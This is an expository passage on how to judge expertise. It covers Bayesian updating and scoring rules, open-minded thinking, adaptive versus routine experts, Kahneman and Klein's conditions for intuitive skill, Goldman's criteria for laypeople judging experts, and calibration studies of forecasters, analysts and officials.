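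The expert in the earlier example gave theory A 80%, saw its prediction fail, and should have dropped to 36%. If she stays at 80%, she adds 0.44², or about 0.19, to an unavoidable 0.23. Her expected score is then 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing could get by saying 50%. If she overreacts and drops to 5%, she adds about 0.10 to the unavoidable 0.23.

These figures assume that somebody eventually finds out whether A is true. If researchers can score only the theory's further predictions, the penalty for stubbornness is smaller. An expert who still gives A 80% will put the chance of another such event at 78%, when the right figure is 52%, which adds about 0.07 to her penalty on each forecast. She will be lucky in the 36% of such cases where A is true, and will score better than the colleague who updated, so the advantage of updating shows only over many claims.

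The result also depends on squaring the gaps. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against a simpler rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 36% chance expects a score of 0.54 if she says so and 0.64 if she says 0%. An audience that judged experts this way would reward them for sounding more certain than they are.

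### Actively open-minded thinking

The formula penalises an expert for misusing the evidence she has, but she may also have failed to look for evidence. The psychologist Jonathan Baron addresses both faults in *Why teach thinking?* (Baron, 1993). He divides thinking into search, which looks for possible answers, evidence and goals, and inference, which weighs what the search has found. The most general fault he sees is myside bias, a tendency to favour whichever possibility is already strong. For example, liberals tend to read articles by liberals and then revise their beliefs as if they had picked the articles at random. Baron's remedy is actively open-minded thinking, searching for reasons why one's first conclusion might be wrong and being willing to change it.

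He cites experiments in which people made a judgment and then listed reasons for or against it. Listing reasons against it reduced their overconfidence, but listing reasons for it made no difference, apparently because they had already been thinking of those. In another study, people gave far more arguments for their own side of a policy question, such as whether their state should require people to return glass bottles for recycling. When the researchers pressed them for more, they came up with many for the other side, which they had known but had not made the effort to recall. A course that taught students to be thorough and fair to both sides substantially reduced the bias, but a course in debating did not.

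Baron also uses the idea to explain why anyone should trust experts. He thinks physicists deserve more trust than astrologers because their theories have survived serious attempts to prove them wrong, a point he takes from Popper. Speed and skill at classifying problems are not enough, because expert astrologers probably have those too. His argument supports self-critical fields better than self-critical individuals, since a physicist who has never questioned a textbook still benefits from the people who did. An individual's own habit of self-criticism matters more when she has to answer a question her field has not yet tested.

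Those habits are hard to measure. Psychologists usually ask people whether they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) linked higher scores for open-mindedness to fuller information gathering and more accurate estimates. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report that scores on their 30-item questionnaire correlated with all 20 parts of a test of rational thinking, and improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone for 17 of them. But they also report that high scorers show as much myside bias as anyone else.

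Their explanation is that people can easily be detached about most beliefs but find it very hard with convictions, the beliefs they are emotionally committed to. Someone thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke can sincerely agree that beliefs should follow evidence. People who show a lot of myside bias on one topic also do not reliably show it on another, so the bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that to learn how someone treats evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to present her with evidence against a belief she holds. An expert's general reputation for open-mindedness is therefore a poor guide to how she will treat evidence against the theory she is known for.

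### Routine and adaptive experts

Many experts are valued for what they can do, and their skills can become outdated just as beliefs can. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, the developmental psychologists Hatano and Inagaki (1984) distinguish routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as their materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them, or invent new ones, when conditions change.

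Hatano and Inagaki contrast a traditional farmer with an amateur who grows African violets in a greenhouse. The farmer's plants and weather vary, so he has to keep adjusting his methods and sees what each adjustment does. In time he learns enough about plants to cope with a strange season or a new disease. The greenhouse controls temperature and humidity, so the amateur can follow the instructions hundreds of times without learning what the flowers need. If the instructions stop working, he can only use trial and error.

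Routine expertise can still be remarkable. Hatano and his colleagues studied abacus masters who had learned to calculate on an imagined abacus. The masters could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but they could repeat only about seven letters or fruit names, as most people can.

Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their materials vary naturally, if little depends on each result, and if the people around them value understanding more than speed. In one of their experiments, college students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Students who expected an evaluation spent longer looking up words but did less to work out passages whose meaning they had to infer. If the same is true of professionals, it is a problem for those we most want to be adaptable, such as surgeons and pilots, because their mistakes can do serious harm. They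 may need simulators or other places to experiment safely.

Hatano and Inagaki acknowledged that the evidence for all this was thin, and their farmer and greenhouse amateur are illustrations, not research subjects. The line between the two kinds of expert may also be less sharp than they suggest. *Re-examining the integration of routine and adaptive expertise*, a review of technical skills in the health professions, argues that every skilled movement involves some adaptation, because repetitive practice varies much more than it appears to.

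### Updating without a theory

Defenders of doctrine can object that expertise is not mainly a matter of updating, since the adaptive farmer knows more about plants than the greenhouse amateur does. Bayes' rule needs likelihoods, which usually come from theories. In the earlier example, the expert could learn from the failed prediction only because theory A gave the event a probability of 0.9 and theory B gave it 0.3. Someone who understood neither theory might give every event a 50% chance under both. All her likelihood ratios would then equal 1, so she would update no more than a dogmatist does.

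Hatano and Inagaki also argue that a person without at least a tentative model cannot tell which of an almost infinite number of variables to watch. The model can be very simple. In their example, a five-year-old girl compared her flowers with her friends' and decided that flowers, like people, collapse from hunger if they eat nothing and get ill if they eat too much. That gave her a reason to pay attention to feeding.

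The objection is correct about what updating requires, but it does not justify loyalty to a doctrine. As Rowbottom pointed out, people can use a theory's predictions without believing the theory. Some likelihoods come from counting. A doctor can learn how often a test is positive in people with and without a disease before anyone understands why the test works. Rough likelihoods are also often good enough. Suppose theory B gave an event a probability of 0.6, but the expert thought it gave 0.3. When the event fails to occur, her confidence in theory A should fall from 80% to 50%, but it falls to 36%. Her squared error, measured from the correct 50%, is 0.02. If she had stayed at 80%, it would have been 0.09.

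The objection does limit what a good general thinker can do alone. Baron accepts that good thinking "cannot help much when specific knowledge is lacking", though it can help someone acquire that knowledge. An outsider who wants to update her beliefs on a virology result has to get the likelihoods from virologists, and if they are wrong about what the result means, she will be wrong too.

### Deciding which assumption failed

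When a prediction fails, even someone with a good theory has to decide what to blame. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. It is why Lakatos's scientists could keep a theory's core and change the assumptions around it. Telling an expert to follow the evidence then seems empty, because she can always do so by blaming something other than her theory.

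How Bayes' rule divides the blame for a failed prediction depends on how much the expert trusted each assumption beforehand. In the earlier calculation about Lakatos's protective belt, a scientist gave her theory a probability of 90% and an auxiliary assumption 60%, and one failure lowered the theory to 78%. If she had given the auxiliary assumption 95%, the same failure would have lowered the theory to 31%. Two experts who initially agree about the theory and see the same result can therefore end up with very different confidence in it without either being dogmatic.

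They can reduce the gap by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. Baron describes how Newton did this with light. A prism turns white light into a spectrum, which suggests that white light is a mixture of colours, but only if the prism separates the light rather than colouring it. Newton used a second prism to turn the spectrum back into white light. This made the rival explanation less plausible, though it did not prove his theory. An expert who blames her instruments after a failure but declines to check them is in a weaker position. Baron replies to Lakatos that science succeeds because scientists criticise one another's work, and that they can learn what is probable without refuting anything decisively.

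### Chasing noise

People who revise their views often may be responding to events that mean very little, and they can then be less accurate than a stubborn expert. Under the same squared-error formula, an expert who stays 10 points away from the right probability has an error of 0.01 per forecast. One who is right on average but swings 20 points too high or too low with each headline has an error of 0.04.

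A large body of evidence for a belief is also a good reason to doubt a report against it. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of a claim, and a study of a kind that is right 80% of the time finds that the claim is false. Her odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%. She can reasonably cite the study's finding as grounds for thinking the study is probably mistaken. Stanovich and Toplak note that this sort of reasoning makes some apparent myside bias rational. But she still has to lower her confidence to 83%. If she calls the study unreliable because of its conclusion and then ignores it, she has counted her earlier belief twice.

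So frequent or large changes are not in themselves a sign of following Bayes' rule, and a forecaster's record can show whether she moves too much. The test is to add up the squares of all the changes in her probability for a claim, including the last one, to 1 or 0, when the answer is known. For someone who updates correctly, this sum averages p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast, so it should average 0.25 if she starts at 50%. If she goes from 50% to 70% and back twice, those changes add 0.16, and the final move from 50% adds 0.25, for a total of 0.41. That total on a single question proves nothing, but if her average over many questions that she starts at 50% is well above 0.25, she is reacting to noise.

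Searching for evidence takes time too, and Baron warns that people "can think too much". A doctor who keeps ordering tests may reach a better-supported diagnosis, but only after the patient needed treatment.

### The dogmatism paradox

The objections so far concern how to update, but in a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about whether someone who knows something should update at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the argument as the philosopher Gilbert Harman reported it. If someone knows that a claim is true, they know that any evidence against it is evidence against something true, and so is misleading. They should disregard evidence they know is misleading, so they can disregard all future evidence against the claim.

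Suppose the claim is that her car is in the car park, where she left it this morning. A reliable colleague, Doug, says he has just seen a car exactly like hers being towed away. Kripke's argument implies that she can ignore him, a later call from the towing company, and even the empty space where she parked.

Harman replied that acquiring evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, she knows that the car is there, so she knows that any report to the contrary would be misleading. After he speaks, she may no longer know that the car is there, in which case she no longer knows that his report is misleading. Suppose she was 99% sure that the car was there, and Doug was 100 times as likely to say this if it had gone as if it had not. The probability that it is there is now just under 50%. If the car is there, Doug's report is still misleading, but she is no longer entitled to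 assume that the car is there.

Most philosophers who study knowledge accepted this reply, but it leaves difficulties. Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid the evidence in advance, for instance by not answering the phone. The statistician I. J. Good had shown in 1967 why avoiding evidence is usually a mistake: if evidence takes very little effort or money to collect, a person does best on average by collecting it. An expert with 80% confidence in theory A expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she never checks the theory's prediction. If she checks, she has a 78% chance of moving to 92% confidence and a 22% chance of moving to 36%, and her expected score improves to about 0.11. She should therefore want to check even though she thinks A is probably true. When evidence takes a lot of effort or money to collect, checking can stop being worthwhile, so a chemist need not travel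 to inspect every supposed perpetual motion machine.

Harman's reply also does not cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a coin has two heads, and it lands heads five times in a row. Each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads, so they are now about 32 in a million. She still knows, in any ordinary sense, that the coin is normal. But if after every five heads she dismisses the tosses as misleading and returns to one in a million, she will never become suspicious, even after twenty heads, when she should put the chance at about 50%. An expert who explains away anomalies one at a time can make the same mistake, even though no single dismissal looks unreasonable.

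The philosopher Rachel Fraser adds the case of Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with Harvey Fletcher by observing tiny charged droplets. Millikan discounted some drops whose values were implausibly far from the rest, and when the physicist Gerald Holton went through his notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how much Millikan had left out. One can defend Millikan by comparing him to someone whose jigsaw puzzle contains stray pieces from another box, and who sensibly puts the strays aside once most of the pieces fit together. That seems fair if Millikan had some other reason to distrust a drop, such as a fault in the apparatus. But if he rejected a drop only because its value looked wrong, he could not count the agreement among the remaining drops as further evidence that their value was right.

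### Telling confidence from dogmatism

A confident expert can look like a dogmatist, because strong beliefs should change slowly. The table shows how the beliefs of three experts change as they see independent results, each favouring a rival theory by ten to one.

| Starting confidence | After one result | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
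| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After one result, the expert who began at 99.9% has correctly moved to 99.0%. Her odds have fallen from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, the same tenfold drop that took the first expert from 80% to 29%. A colleague might still accuse her of ignoring the evidence, because her confidence has fallen by less than a percentage point. At this stage she sounds like the expert at 100%, since both would say they are almost sure.

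One way to tell them apart is to ask each beforehand what evidence would bring her to even odds. The expert at 99.9% can answer that three results like these would do it, provided they are independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty instrument count for little more than one. The expert at 100% has no answer, or gives one and then finds a reason to reject each result when it arrives. Whoever asks the question therefore also has to check whether her belief changes when the results come in.

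The results she names must also have a realistic chance of occurring. Someone who gives a rival theory one chance in a billion needs nine results of this strength before she reaches even odds. In a field that produces one every ten years, she will not change her mind during her career, even if she is sincere about what would persuade her. A chemist can doubt perpetual motion that strongly because one carefully controlled demonstration could provide as much evidence as all nine results. Economists seldom get such a decisive test, so they have less justification for such confidence.

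When a claim turns out false, the Brier score penalizes near-certainty almost as much as certainty. An expert who gave the claim a 99.9% probability scores 0.998, and one who gave it 100% scores 1. Waghmare and Ziegel describe another rule, the logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, the first expert's penalty is about 6.9 and the second's is infinite, so no number of good forecasts afterwards can bring the second expert's average back down.

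## Expertise as a proven record in a learnable field

Some people think that a record of good results, such as a forecaster's scores, is what makes someone an expert, whether she achieved them by following a doctrine, by revising her beliefs, or in a way she cannot explain. On this view, a doctor whose patients recover more often than other doctors' similar patients is an expert even if she is stubborn and has not read a journal in years.

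### Truth and repeated success

Alvin Goldman has done the most to define expertise by results. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) says an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also know a substantial number of truths about the field and be able to use them to answer new questions. Being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Someone who has read everything in a field but is mostly wrong about its main questions is an expert only in a weak sense.

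Defining an expert by counting beliefs causes some problems. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, reports the philosopher Oliver Scholz's objection that laypeople have few beliefs about a technical subject, so they may have fewer false ones than the expert. Someone who has never heard of quarks, for example, has no false beliefs about them. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, suggests that a comparatively high ratio of true beliefs to false ones may be enough to make someone an expert. He also offers a more practical definition, under which an expert can help others solve problems in a field that they could not solve alone.

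Goldman also considers defining an expert as someone who has better evidence than most people and believes in accordance with it. This is close to the view that experts are good at updating. An eighth-century physician might have followed the best evidence available and still believed many false things about disease. She would be an expert under this definition, but if expertise is defined by truth, she is one only in comparison with other people of her time. Goldman prefers to define expertise by truth because people consult experts to get true answers, and because philosophers disagree about what counts as good evidence. He accepts that we may not learn for centuries who the real experts were.

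A definition based on truth must also account for lucky guesses. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson did this by requiring superior performance that a person can reproduce, and Larrick and Feiler took their definition from him. A short record is weak evidence of skill. About 25% of people flipping coins would answer at least 12 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, but only about 3% would answer at least 60 of 100 correctly. Even so, about 28 of a thousand coin-flippers would reach 60, so anyone who picks out the best records afterwards will find some lucky people among the skilled ones. A tester can separate them by giving them all another hundred questions.

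Becoming an expert often takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, according to Larrick and Feiler, although some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000. These figures come from people who succeeded, many of whom probably kept going because they were talented, so an average person might need longer or never get there. People also stop improving when the work stops challenging them, so years of service are weak evidence of skill. Someone who strums simple pop songs for 10,000 hours will not become a master guitarist. Ericsson, who studied how people become experts, recommended deliberate practice, which means working attentively on a specific task that is unfamiliar but relevant to future challenges.

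### Which occupations produce skill

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and sorted them by whether their experienced members performed well. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, summarise his lists:

| Experts did well | Experts did poorly | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
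| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts | |

Psychiatrists train far longer than grain inspectors, so length of education does not explain the division. Shanteau looked instead for differences in the tasks. Experts did well when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they were judging did not change as they judged it. An admissions officer lacks much of this feedback because she can find out how the students she admitted did, but not how the ones she rejected would have done.

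Kahneman and Klein believe that most experts are like the people in the right-hand column, skilled at some of their professional tasks but not others. They call this fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are cheap. Calibration also varies between occupations and tasks. So a good record in one task is not evidence of skill in another, even when both are part of the same job.

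### How two opposed researchers came to agree

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts. Klein belonged to the naturalistic decision making school, which studies how experienced people make decisions at work and tends to admire them. Kahneman belonged to the heuristics-and-biases school, which looks for systematic errors in judgment, and he admitted he enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts caught out. They spent several years on a joint paper, published in 2009 with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree".

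Klein's school grew out of research on chess masters, who can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list their options and compare them. The researchers expected them to compare just two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. A commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible plan comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in that building. If he thinks it would work, he gives the order, and if he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan. If he cannot easily adjust it, he imagines the next most plausible plan.

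Other researchers in this school studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses. This is the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, but outsiders were able to put much of it into words.

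Kahneman's school began with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman read the book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He had a strong sense of how each candidate would do, and it persisted even after the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no value. A 2000 review of 136 such studies found that formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and neither did better in 65.

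One reason is that people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighted each part of the test. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no extra information, but they applied each clinician's own rules the same way every time.

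Klein's school also compared professionals with their best colleagues, while Kahneman's compared them with the best available formula. An expert can do well by the first standard and badly by the second, so both schools could be right. But Klein's school usually identified experts by asking their colleagues, who might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Although these colleagues had seen the fires, the most admired experts in this research mostly owed their status to reputation and had no scored record.

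### A fire commander and a political forecaster

Kahneman and Klein adopted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of what she has learned, and that gives her the answer. This can work only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably connected with what happens next. She must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

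A fire commander usually meets both conditions. Fire behaves much the same from one house to the next, and a building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. The commander goes to many fires, sees within minutes whether his plan is working, and spends years talking about fires with colleagues. But Kahneman and Klein mention a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding, where the usual signs may mislead even an experienced crew.

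Someone who forecasts politics ten or twenty years ahead probably meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein ask what would have happened if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how, and nobody could have seen the cue in the eggs. The feedback is also poor, because by the time the forecaster's first ten-year forecasts can be checked, she has made ten more years' worth without knowing how the first ones turned out. A single event such as the collapse of the Soviet Union may settle dozens of forecasts at once, so she gets far fewer separate lessons than she makes forecasts.

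Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. Luck matters a lot in poker, but good bets win more often than bad ones, and people can learn to tell them apart. Even prompt feedback can teach the wrong lesson, though. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. His record would have looked excellent, which is a problem for anyone who judges experts by their records alone.

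Kahneman and Klein say that long-range political forecasting is impossible, mainly because the experts Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, but this evidence does not establish that. The experts may have missed weak cues, and Kahneman and Klein themselves say that formulas sometimes find cues too weak for people to notice. It would also be circular to explain the experts' failure by the unpredictability of politics and then infer that unpredictability from their failure. Their argument that nobody can predict share prices, which is the same as Cochrane's, is better because it does not depend on anyone's forecasting record. For politics, one would have to see whether any person or method repeatedly beats chance, and success on short-run questions might not carry over to long-run ones.

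### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein think most people cannot tell from how sure they feel whether their intuitions are right, so an expert's confidence may not show others when to trust her. Skilled and mistaken intuitions both simply come to mind, and nothing about how they feel shows where they came from. In their example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, but about half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, and up to 90% at less selective universities, gave the wrong answer without checking it.

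Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. A candidate, his friend and his former coach might all tell an interviewer that he is decisive. If the friend and the coach are only repeating what he told them, she learns almost nothing more from them, but she will probably feel surer.

Some professionals know their limits. Kahneman and Klein mention weather forecasters and engineers, who tend to refuse questions outside their competence. These professionals use standard methods, get clear feedback, and face direct consequences for their mistakes. An expert's confidence means most when she has had a chance to find out when she was wrong. An outsider therefore does better to ask about the expert's field and training than about how sure she feels.

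### How an outsider can identify an expert

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence.

A layperson comparing two experts can listen to their arguments, but she will often be unable to tell whether the technical claims are true or support the conclusion. She can notice if one expert answers every point the other makes and the other never answers back, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because people can acquire both with coaching.

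A layperson comparing experts can count how many other experts agree with each. This helps only if those others did not all get their opinion from the same source. Suppose she thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an expert who is right 70% of the time on such questions says it is true. She should now think it 70% likely. How much a second expert's agreement should change her estimate depends on how much more likely he is to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

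| The second expert | Chance he agrees if the claim is true | Chance he agrees if it is false | Probability after he agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the first | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Usually follows the first, true or not | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Listens to the first but checks the reasons | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| Works independently, equally accurate | 70% | 30% | 84% |

A thousand followers who repeat a guru's claims add no evidence for them, and a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group of imitators. Agreement among people trained in a single doctrine is therefore hard to interpret, because they may share its mistakes as well as its truths. Goldman thinks such common influences are widespread, but that scientists who criticise one another's work are at least partly independent.

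Credentials are based on the judgment of other experts. A university awards a degree when its examiners think that the student has learned the methods and facts they consider basic. The degree is good evidence if the examiners know their subject, but an outsider trying to find out who the experts are doesn't yet know whether they do.

Conflicts of interest are easier to check. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies fund studies of their most promising drugs, so it does not measure bias exactly. But if only one of two experts has something to gain, an outsider has a reason to prefer the other. A bias that everyone in a field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding,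 is much harder to detect.

Past results may be the best evidence of the five, according to Goldman. He argues that outsiders can use them even if they couldn't have answered the expert's questions themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. Few people alive today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about eclipses, other people can tell that she knows something they don't, without understanding her calculations. In the same way, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car runs after a mechanic has worked on it.

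Goldman adds that guessing is unlikely to explain many such successes, because a doctor has thousands of medicines to choose from and most would not help. People can also extend their trust from an expert with a proven record to others she has trained or recommends, though with less certainty, since good practitioners are not always good teachers.

Track records can be hard to check, interpret and compare. During a trial, a juror cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. In some fields, laypeople cannot interpret the results, such as the output of a particle accelerator. Comparisons are fair only when the tasks are similarly difficult. Weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis, and a surgeon who takes only easy cases can have a better survival rate than a more skilled colleague who takes hard ones.

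### Are experts too biased to trust?

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks we should not treat an expert's word as evidence at all. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013), he argued that "the expert says so" is a poor reason for believing something, because studies have found experts only slightly more accurate than chance. In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argued that experts have much the same biases as novices. The way a choice is described affects physicians as well as patients, and the first number mentioned influences estate agents as well as students. Professional philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they read the cases, just as other people's do.

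Mizrahi searched a database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment", to avoid choosing only studies that suited him, and found 17 relevant ones. None found experts immune to bias, but several found differences between experts and novices. Irrelevant information about a case influenced fingerprint experts less than it did novices, and clinicians were less prone than students to favour information that confirmed their first impression. In another study, experienced psychologists were more prone than novices to give too much weight to signs of illness.

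These findings are good evidence that expertise does not remove bias, but Mizrahi needs them to show that experts are unreliable. He assumes that an expert's judgment is evidence only if she is free of the biases that novices have, and that is too strict. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and the seller asks for $500,000. If an estate agent values it at $420,000 and a novice at $470,000, the asking price may have influenced both of them, but the agent is much closer to the true value. Someone who searches for studies of bias will not usually learn how large that advantage is.

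Seidel had replied to Mizrahi's first paper, which concerned accuracy. He pointed out that the failures of merely reputed experts do not discredit real ones. He also objected that Mizrahi relied heavily on predictions, which are riskier than most of what experts say. A chemistry professor, for example, spends far more time teaching students what chemists already know than making predictions. Nearly all of Mizrahi's studies came from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where complexity makes prediction unusually hard, so they offer little evidence about physicists.

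Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, objects that if we stop calling people experts whenever they turn out to be wrong, no study could ever show that experts are unreliable. Seidel had admitted the same danger. Researchers can avoid it by keeping records, picking the experts by their results on one set of questions and then testing them on another. If the experts' advantage disappears, the researchers have learned that it was luck without changing the definition of an expert.

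Seidel's other two points are stronger, and Mizrahi's idea of chance also has a problem. Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that gave the right time 55% of the time, and he says that a novice who guesses has an even chance of being right. That is true of yes-or-no questions. But if only one of 100 drugs will work, a guesser picks it 1% of the time, and a doctor who picks it 55% of the time knows a great deal. An expert can also be useful when she is unsure. Botting (2018) argues that an expert who holds a claim tentatively can give other people a strong reason to hold it tentatively too. If she is well calibrated, her uncertainty is accurate information.

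Mizrahi would prefer algorithms, or experts who use them, wherever these have proved more reliable, and he does not want people to rely on their own guesses. Someone who judges experts by their records can agree and still consult a human expert on tasks where the human's record is better.

### Diagnosis, forecasting and missing records

Another objection is that researchers have been testing experts on the wrong task. Grawitch argues in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that an expert's job is to make sense of present problems. A good consultant asks questions, decides what other information to collect, and revises her assessment as it comes in. If a client demands an immediate prediction about the distant future, the consultant has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and her accuracy falls toward that of a coin toss. Goldman agrees that forecasting is only one kind of expertise, and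 an unusually hard one. People can also be experts on the past or on the laws of physics.

Grawitch is right that a poor forecaster may be a good diagnostician, but we still need a way to check the diagnoses, and that often involves a short-run prediction. A mechanic who blames the fuel pump implies that the car will run with a new one. When a doctor diagnoses an infection, a laboratory test may later confirm it or rule it out. A historian who explains a war by a secret promise implies that letters in an unopened archive might mention it. An explanation with no consequences that anyone could check may be true, but nobody can build a record of success by giving such explanations.

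Many fields could keep records but don't. Grawitch observes that by the time a prediction comes due, few people remember it in enough detail to judge it, and even fewer go back to the assumptions behind it. Meanwhile, confident speakers get the attention. Without a record, an outsider can't tell whether a person is skilled or unskilled. The best substitute is to ask, as Kahneman and Klein do, whether her field has valid cues and whether she has had the feedback to learn them. The answers can show whether she could have become skilled, but not whether she did. Where outcomes eventually become known, a hospital or company could start a record with little effort by having its experts write down their judgments, with probabilities, before the results come in.

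## How well calibrated experts are, field by field

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its public rain forecasts across the country since 1965, so researchers can compare a large number of forecasts with the weather that followed. Most other professions lack such records, so researchers have had to create them by asking doctors, executives or officials for probabilities and then finding out what was true.

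### Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied these records in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) and concluded that US forecasters could state well-calibrated probabilities. When forecasters in Chicago gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time, and the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies over nearly the whole range.

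Ranges are a harder test, because people in most occupations make them much too narrow. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, asked forecasters for ranges with a 50% or 75% chance of containing the next maximum or minimum temperature. The 50% ranges contained it about 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges about 73%.

Calibration varies even in meteorology. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts from 2004 to 2006 were fairly well calibrated up to about three days ahead and less so after that. The miscalibration came partly from a policy of avoiding forecasts of exactly 50%, presumably because they sound unhelpful.

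Intelligence analysts also did well. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports on the Middle East and found that the analysts' discrimination and calibration were both very good. Their miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policy-makers, as one might expect of people who are held accountable for their mistakes. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of the error afterwards, without any knowledge of the Middle East, by moving the probabilities further from 50%.

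These analysts partly chose what to forecast, and easy predictions, such as that a stable monarchy will survive the next six months, earn good scores. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) summarises two studies that found worse calibration in other intelligence forecasts. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others, and poor calibration overall.

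### Officials, physicians, executives and economists

The same article reports a much larger study of military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four defence colleges. The 1,894 participants made 63,130 judgments about statements such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score on those statements works out at 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and 96% of the individuals would have improved their scores by making every judgment less certain.

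The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, while statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 points. An official with this habit will tend to overestimate threats and the chance that a military operation will succeed.

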